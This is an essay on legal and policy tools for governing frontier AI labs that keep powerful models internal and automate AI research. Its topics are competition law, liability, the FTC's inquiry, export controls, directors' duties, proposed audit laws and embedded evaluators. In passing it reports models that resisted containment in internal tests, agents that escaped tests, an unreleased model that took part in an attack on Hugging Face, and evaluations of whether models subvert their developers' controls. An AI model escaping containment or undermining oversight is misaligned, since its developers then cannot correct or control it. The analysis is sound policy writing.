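Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely.

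The sources are anonymous, but some of the gap is visible from outside. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some people see a compromise in which the labs keep their strongest models and sell products based on them to businesses and scientists.

That would stop customers from misusing B, but it wouldn't make B itself any safer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since one of the models that carried it out had not yet been released.

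Secrecy also concentrates power. When a lab sells its best model, its customers and competitors get roughly the same abilities as its own staff, and defenders can use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. If the lab keeps B to itself, no one else has those abilities. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or a decisive advantage in a narrower area such as hacking or persuasion. It calls these risks speculative, but points to many past companies that used such imbalances to cause widespread harm. Automated research would widen the gap, because the lab would be using B to build C while everyone else was still using a model older than B.

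A lab that keeps its best work off the market also gives up revenue it needs to buy chips, so competition might force it to release that work. This pressure weakens if B can earn money in other ways, such as designing drugs or trading shares for the lab. Regulators would apply the usual rules to the drugs or trades, but those rules don't require the lab to share B.

### Competition law

Competition law exists to deal with private economic power, but a lab that pulls ahead because A built an excellent B does not thereby violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolies. Section 2 forbids a company to monopolise a market. Courts require proof that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by making a better product.

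The lab doesn't generally have to share B either. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with. A narrow exception covers a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to damage it. If the lab used B to write accounting software, then cut off the accounting firms that had built their products on its older models, those firms could argue that the exception applies, but it would be hard for them to win.

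Section 1 of the same Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several labs agreed to keep their strongest models off the market for safety reasons, a customer could complain that they had conspired to restrict supply. A lab that made the same decision alone would not face that complaint, so competition law could obstruct labs that hold back together more than it obstructs a single lab that keeps the best model to itself.

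### Negligence and product liability

Suppose B escapes from the lab's computers and shuts down a hospital's network, and patients die. Their families could sue the lab for negligence, even without an AI statute and even if the lab never sold B. They would have to show that the lab owed the patients a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that its carelessness caused the deaths. The prospect of paying damages should make the lab more careful.

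The families would first have difficulty proving that the lab was careless. Few accepted standards exist for containing a model like B, so a court would look at what other labs do, though it could decide that the whole industry was careless. The families could cite the lab's own safety framework as evidence of what it knew to be prudent. Causation might be even harder to prove. If A wrote most of B's training program and nobody at the lab fully understands it, the families may be unable to identify the decision that led to the escape. The lab could not shift the blame to A, because A is not a legal person, but the families would still have to show that people at the lab were careless in relying on it.

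Negligence law is also badly suited to very large or purely potential harms. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so beyond that point the threat of damages provides no further deterrence. Before any harm occurs, an outsider who merely thinks the lab is taking too much risk generally has no claim.

Product liability claims can be easier for victims to win, because for some defects they don't have to prove carelessness. For a design defect, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Lawyers still dispute whether software counts as a product. Product liability law applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, so it would not cover a model that the lab kept to itself. Selling B would therefore expose the lab to product liability claims that it could avoid by using B privately, even if the private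 use were more dangerous.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

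The FTC is now using this power to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation became public amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The agency then subpoenaed both companies, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports. It demanded records on those incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International, 2026).

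A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation. The easiest case for the agency to bring would be for deception, if a lab assured customers that its models could not leave their test environments when it knew that one had. The agency could also argue that testing B without adequate containment is unfair, because an escape is likely to injure consumers. It would struggle to argue that a lab acts unfairly by quietly using B to build C when no consumer has dealt with either model and nothing has escaped.

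The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for many years, with penalties for breaking it. Such an order can require the company to destroy a model. In 2021, the agency settled with Everalbum, a photo app maker, over claims that it had misled users about facial recognition, and the company had to delete the algorithms it had built with users' photos. The FTC required this because of how Everalbum had used people's data, so a lab that trained B on lawfully obtained data would not face the same complaint.

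### How export law took two models offline

The Commerce Department's export regulations cover technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, as Lawfare explains.

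Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026, the same week it released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the decision to another American company's warning to officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

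Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company objected that the letter did not specify the national security concern. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

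Two weeks later, Commerce let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the company had also committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

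The legal basis was shaky. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but neither had ever supported a worldwide ban on access by every foreign national. The harder question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. The user receives the answer but not the weights, and the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

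According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce's best reply is that foreign labs can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already excludes software in machine-readable form, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

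Commerce would have a better case against a secret model. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology, and some of a lab's researchers need that access. Export law is therefore one of the few American laws that could restrict B while it stayed inside the lab. But it restricts only which people may handle B. American citizens, permanent residents and A could all keep working with it, because the restriction covers only foreign nationals. Such an order would slow the research less as A did more of it.

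The episode makes Ball's claim harder to judge than it was in February. The letter was a specific legal limit on what one lab could do with two models, but it came from a general statute, concerned hacking and lasted less than three weeks. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes the letter as the mandatory approval regime that the president's June 2 order had expressly ruled out. The head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

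Ball was right that no standing rule limits what labs do with such models, but an official can stop a release in an afternoon without publishing any criteria. Informal pressure may also be enough to limit a release. On the day Commerce partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The company had already complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

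### One government, or everyone

A lab that wants to give B to the US government needs little more than a contract. The contract's terms may limit what the government then does with B more than any AI statute does, although the Constitution still applies. A lab may legally refuse the government's terms, but it can lose federal business by doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to the R Street Institute, the Pentagon had never before given an American company that label. Lawfare calls the label legally dubious, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

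This choice could concentrate power even more than secrecy does, because a government that alone has B could combine it with its police and army, which a lab that keeps B secret doesn't have.

Commerce can require a licence for exports that would help military intelligence in the countries its rule lists, and sanctions bar sales to some other foreign buyers. There is no general licence requirement for exporting the weights of a powerful model. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The government never enforced it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. To stop a sale of B to a friendly government, Commerce would probably have to send another letter.

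Even the Biden rule would have let the lab publish B's weights, because it covered only models whose makers kept the weights closed. The export regulations also exclude software that is already widely available, so once the weights are public, Commerce has little left to control. Commerce could try to send a letter forbidding publication beforehand, but that would invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

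Publishing a model is also the only choice that nobody can reverse. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. If someone altered a copy and used it in an attack, the victims could sue the lab for negligence. The lab would answer that a criminal outside its control had caused the harm.

### Can shareholders hold directors responsible?

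Company law imposes duties on the people who make these choices. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts held in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about serious risks reaches them. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors set up no reporting system, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

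*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave this duty more force. Contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the company's board appeared to have had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. According to a post from Stanford Law School, safety and control are just as central to a company whose products depend on AI that improves AI. If the board never asks whether people approve the changes that A makes, its members may be personally liable. A 2023 case about McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas, so the chief technology officer who designed the process could also be a defendant.

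The argument depends on bad faith, because carelessness is not enough. The post cites choices such as switching off permanent logs to gain speed, or letting a model deploy its own code without a second check. Companies make these choices because monitoring is expensive and few people can do it. The post argues that this makes the failure deliberate, and so easier to present as bad faith. That inference seems too quick, because a director can knowingly approve a cheaper process in the honest belief that it is safe enough.

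These suits are hard to win. After hackers used SolarWinds' software updates to break into thousands of customers' systems, including those of federal agencies, shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors broke the law or disregarded clear warnings in bad faith. No court has yet applied the doctrine to self-improvement, as the post acknowledges.

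California's SB 53 may make such a suit easier to win because it turns some safety failures into breaches of law, which courts treat more severely than bad business judgement. It also requires quarterly whistleblower reports, and a director who had received one could hardly claim ignorance.

Even so, a board that reads a frank report on B's dangers, discusses it and votes to build C has probably met its duty under *Caremark*. The doctrine requires directors to inform themselves and obey the law, but lets them decide which risks to take. Any damages go to the company rather than to the people B has harmed, and shareholders seldom sue over risks that are making them money.

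Frontier labs may also be poor targets for lawsuits, since their directors can point to frameworks, risk reports and safety committees. Stanford Law School suggests that a clearer test case might come from a mid-sized logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. The company's directors may not know this is happening.

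## Should governments set standards now, or first check that labs keep their own rules?

Ball identified four gaps in the rules but argued that governments should not fill them yet. In Hyperdimensional, he called trusting the labs to handle the details "the best option on the table", provided that independent experts check whether the labs deserve that trust. The opposing view is that some safeguards are already clear enough to require, and that AI is taking over AI research too quickly for governments to wait for better ones.

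### Ball's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows which safeguards and standards are best for frontier AI.
2. Officials would therefore probably choose badly, and could leave safety and security worse than they are now.
3. More capable AI will change what standards can achieve, and experience with it will change what people want from them.
4. For now, labs should choose and disclose their own safeguards, and independent bodies should verify that they do what they have disclosed.

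Events have mostly supported the claim that nobody knows the best safeguards. By August 2026, even the best research-based tests could barely distinguish between Anthropic's strongest models. If a law passed in February had required labs to rely on those tests, regulators would soon have been getting results that contained very little useful information.

But a government can require minimum safeguards without knowing which are best. Clymer and colleagues propose four measures, which came out of a two-day workshop with participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The team works at both Chinese and Western institutions, so the list reflects views from more than one country and more than one company.

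| Minimum measure | When a lab needs it | What the law requires in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the lab trains and tests its systems | Before agents do most of its research | No frontier AI law requires this understanding |
| Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Before agents do most of its research | The EU Code asks signatories to guard against AI insiders; American law has no specific duty |
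| Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research | Before agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic levels | The EU gets reports on covered models; California gets summaries of labs' own assessments; no US federal duty |
| Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Before agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic levels | "Adequate" protection for covered models in the EU; American labs must keep their own promises |

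These are goals, and a legislator could not simply copy them into a statute. To catch agents misusing chips, for example, a lab might monitor them, cap the computing power for each experiment, or both. The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

Still, some measures are easier to turn into law than others. A government doesn't need to know how to fix a danger to require labs to report it, so ignorance about safeguards is no reason to delay the reporting duty. Ball supports disclosure anyway. Security is harder to legislate because RAND's experts disagreed about which protections work. Clymer and colleagues go well beyond disclosure, suggesting that governments may need to test internal models continuously, survey technical staff and acquire new legal powers to step in quickly.

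### Would officials choose badly?

The best evidence for Ball's low opinion of official rule-making is the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two models offline at very short notice. But the episode could also support setting standards in law. Officials improvised because no statute specified when they could stop a release or what a lab had to do to resume it.

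The EU's Code of Practice is a better example of deliberate rule-making. Independent experts drafted it, and it lets each lab decide how much risk is acceptable. Nobody appears to have shown that it made labs less safe, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties only since August, so there has been little time to find out.

Accounting, Ball's favourite example, also counts against him here, because private experts write the standards and a federal regulator makes them binding. If officials are bad at drafting technical rules, that is a reason to have someone else draft them, but it isn't a reason to leave labs without binding rules.

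His point about timing is stronger. At the low end of his forecast, labs would produce a noticeably better model every one to two months, so they would produce 12 to 24 of them in the two years it might take to write a standard. This is a good argument for rules that expire or that an expert body can revise quickly, but a poor one for waiting, since Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They use the term "adaptation lag" for the danger that safeguards and governments fall further behind as capabilities improve faster.

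Waiting also makes more sense when people can learn from mistakes and correct them. Nobody can retrieve stolen weights, and people may not be able to regain control of an escaped model. Ball could reply that a bad standard may also cause irreversible harm, for instance by keeping a lab's best safety researchers busy testing for outdated dangers. That risk is real, but more detailed rules increase it. A duty to report dangers or detect rogue agents would take much less of the researchers' time than a fixed list of tests.

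The biggest omission in Ball's argument is competition. A lab that would like to take more precautions may not do so if its rivals won't, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. Checking each lab against its own rules doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse, because a lab that expects an inspection has more reason to promise little. A minimum standard for all labs would remove some of the advantage a lab gets from taking fewer precautions than its rivals.

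Even so, binding rules need verification as much as voluntary ones do. Any agreement among labs to slow down would need it too, because each lab would want proof that the others had slowed down. Ball's institutions are therefore worth building whichever side is right about standards. He is probably right to oppose detailed technical rules for now. But the case for waiting was always weaker for a few minimum duties, and it has weakened further since February, as agents have escaped from tests and METR has found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

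### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Ball stresses that financial audits are cheap and estimates that auditors' fees average less than 0.10 percent of a listed company's revenue. At that rate, a lab with $500 million in revenue would pay at most $500,000 a year, and one with $50 billion would pay at most $50 million.

Evaluators have little outside evidence for checking a lab's claims about its automated research. Suppose a lab promises that a person will approve every change model A makes to model B's training program. An evaluator who wants to verify this has to rely on the lab's logs and staff, and perhaps on the lab's own AI to read the logs. By contrast, an auditor of a supermarket chain can check the chain's sales against bank records and ask suppliers what it owes them.

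Accountants also have detailed principles to apply, which AI evaluators lack. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a lab should see or how they should report it. Two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree about whether it would sabotage its successor. Accounts also mostly describe the past year, while a safety claim is largely a forecast of what a new system will do.

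Financial auditing became as trustworthy as it is partly through failures that nobody wants to repeat in AI auditing. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

### What a verification organisation would do

Ball proposes independent verification organisations, private groups of experts that would check whether labs meet their stated safety commitments. They would report their findings publicly and privately, and help write technical standards as they learned what works. They could also tell the government how automated research was affecting jobs, competition and national security. Ball thinks private bodies would recruit experts and adopt new technology more easily than a government agency, but he wants federal agencies to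 oversee them.

No new law is strictly necessary, because an insurer could agree to cover some of a lab's legal liability only if the lab passed verification. The insurer would then risk its own money, but only up to the policy limit, and the worst outcomes would cost far more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a stronger version by Hadfield and Clark (2026), in which governments would require labs to submit to licensed private regulators.

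Ball disclosed that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such bodies, and is an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He also disclosed a small stake in a startup that works on AI insurance.

### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed American plan for licensing these organisations is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026). Jay Obernolte is a Republican representative from California and Lori Trahan a Democrat from Massachusetts. They released the 269-page text on June 4 to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The scheme would work like this:

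1. An organisation applies to CAISI for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing labs' safeguards and keeping its methods current.
2. Each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue hires a licensed organisation within a year of the law's enactment, and gets an audit every six months.
3. The lab provides unredacted records and access to its systems and staff. It may impose narrow confidentiality rules, but the organisation has to report any material limit on what it saw.
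4. The organisation tells CAISI whether the lab followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. A named official signs the report.
5. The lab has 30 days to tell CAISI how it will respond, and must include the organisation's opinion of that response.

If new information overturns a favourable finding, the organisation must tell CAISI within seven days. A lab that refuses access could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so refusing for a month could cost $30 million. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its reported budget.

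The judgement about adequacy matters most, and it goes beyond the Illinois audits. It means the draft does not really postpone setting standards, because each organisation would need its own standard, which CAISI would approve when it issued the licence.

The test is permissive. A lab has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. In a hypothetical case, if people expect model B to produce benefits worth $500 billion and it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion. B passes easily, though plenty of people would refuse to take that chance. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability reliably, either, and an organisation that put it at 6 percent would calculate an expected loss of $600 billion and fail the same model.

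The draft does not make clear what happens after a failing grade. The lab must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", but the draft does not clearly require it to follow the organisation's advice or stop work. CAISI could write rules on when correction is mandatory. Another clause would bar governments from regulating companies using information those companies share with CAISI, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's duty to refer violations to the Attorney General.

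The draft's rules on reporting incidents are much stricter than California's. A lab would have to report any loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

In exchange, the proposal would impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban would probably displace much of SB 53 and the annual audits in Illinois. It appears to start immediately, while labs would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The federal audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, leaving time for only four or five at each lab.

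Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, in July. The bill keeps the draft's independent audits.

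### Evaluators inside the labs

While Congress debated, labs voluntarily began giving outside evaluators more access. Evaluators had previously seen mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the model.

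In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

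EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

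OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors see only what their agreed scope of work requires, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Lab | Team or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
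| METR | Anthropic | Six staff | Risks from the company's models and practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
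| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Models' internal activity during training |

The Apollo project is especially relevant to automated research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of their successors as well as their own.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the unusually detailed terms of publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

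That last right matters because it lets readers learn that something is missing, though not what. Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's study of acceleration show how much an evaluator can lose even when the company has no veto. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

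Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Goodfire's role looks more like consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) offer a four-level scale for comparing such arrangements. AAL-1, or limited assurance, is a time-limited audit of a system. AAL-4, or very high assurance, is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. From AAL-2 upwards, according to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, auditors need months of deep access and the authority to interview staff, and they must examine governance, security and risk management as well as the models.

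By that measure, Transluce's six weeks are too short for AAL-2. Apollo has enough time, but its agreed scope covers model behaviour, not the company's management or overall security. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a lab learns a lot from conversations, which depend on staff feeling free to talk. On October 9, about a month before the embedded programme began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

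OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

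The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish employees for carelessly sharing secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But an employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less, whatever OpenAI intended. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at the company found the new programme's conditions unacceptable.

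The Great American AI Act would only partly solve this problem. It would give auditors a right of access to a lab's staff, and its whistleblower section covers contractors as well as employees. But that section protects people who take concerns to officials, Congress or their own managers, and does not list verification organisations. A researcher in a dispute like Korbak's might therefore have a duty to cooperate with an auditor but no clear protection for doing so. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to that list.

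### Capture, cost and a shortage of auditors

Ball himself warned that the industry might capture its verifiers. A company that pays its auditor can usually replace it with a more lenient one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The American draft requires auditing organisations to disclose their funding but still lets each lab choose its auditor. A regulator could do better by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on all the labs.

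Social ties can influence evaluators as well as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

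The charge about independence seems overstated, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close its models were to a threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR itself denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. Only a law can make access permanent, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary verification for long.

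Capture can also affect legislation. Ball feared that verifiers and labs might lobby together for rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic has already written a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a reworking of the FRONTIER Act that toughens some parts and softens others. Mowshowitz was not sure the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

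New companies worry more about the cost. The American draft protects most of them by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from audits. A company just above that threshold could still struggle. If its fees matched the accounting average, it would pay about $500,000 a year, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a team of six specialists. Ball hopes that AI can do much of the checking cheaply. That would reduce the cost, but an auditor who relies on a lab's own model to inspect the lab loses some independence.

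Verification can also become mere paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that its audits check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but it does not require access to a system's developers or its underlying code. The American draft guards against empty audits by requiring a judgement on adequacy and letting CAISI revoke the licence of an organisation whose methods have become obsolete. But it weakens the incentive to be careful by making organisations immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Perhaps nobody would take the job without some protection, but a cap on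 damages would have preserved more of that incentive.

Finding qualified people may be the tightest limit. If 5 to 15 companies each needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 to 90 evaluators in total who understand frontier research and don't work for a lab. That is not many people, but the labs want to hire the same ones. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Money can pay to train more evaluators, but training takes time. Huo (2026) also reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the science they would be learning is in doubt.

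## How could a law define the self-improvement it limits?

An evaluator can tell whether a lab has obeyed a limit on self-improvement only if the law defines self-improvement. A ban on using AI to build AI would outlaw ordinary programming at frontier labs, where engineers now routinely work with coding agents. If the law instead banned only AI development with no human involvement, a lab could easily avoid the ban by having one employee approve the AI's work.

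The hard cases are those in which AI does much of the work but people still direct it. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account of a largely automated process for training new experimental models, in which AI systems run the experiments and people direct them. Scribner defines recursive self-improvement as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. OpenAI's process does not meet that definition, but it does meet the broader one that some companies use.

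The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a research programme on this problem with a grant of $875,000. It says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The focus on configurations is useful because the same model can be a coding assistant with one set of permissions and a closed loop with another, and a definition based only on the model would miss that difference.

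### What researchers think of red lines

The best evidence on what experts would accept comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from frontier labs, four who had left such labs and nine from universities. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. (Bodkin and colleagues, citing the same interviews, give 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.)

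The participants disagreed about whether to set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a strong response from developers or governments when someone crosses them. Even supporters of red lines saw three difficulties.

One difficulty in defining self-improvement is the "specification problem". A rule such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes a danger that nobody can measure. Compliance with a rule such as "no model may score above 80 percent on this research benchmark" is easy to measure, but a harmless model might score 85 percent and a dangerous one 79.

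Enforcement is also difficult. A researcher at a frontier lab expected that getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Defining self-improvement adds to the difficulty, because even improving a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can speed up AI training.

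The remaining difficulty is timing the limit so that it applies early enough to be useful but not so early that it blocks useful work. A former lab researcher still saw some merit in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule can be worth having if everyone can see whether a lab has broken it.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. That is a good reason to start with disclosure. A lab would still need to know what to disclose, but a slightly wrong definition does much less damage if it triggers a report rather than a ban.

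The study's sample was not random, and most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited declined or did not reply. The interviews also took place before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

### How much of the work AI does

The simplest trigger would be the share of the work done by AI. For example, a law could apply once AI does more than half of the work on a new model. But it is hard to decide what to count. Google DeepMind's two figures for September 2026 were 91.3 percent of code changes and 11.9 percent of merge requests, so the lab would be far above that threshold by the first measure and far below it by the second.

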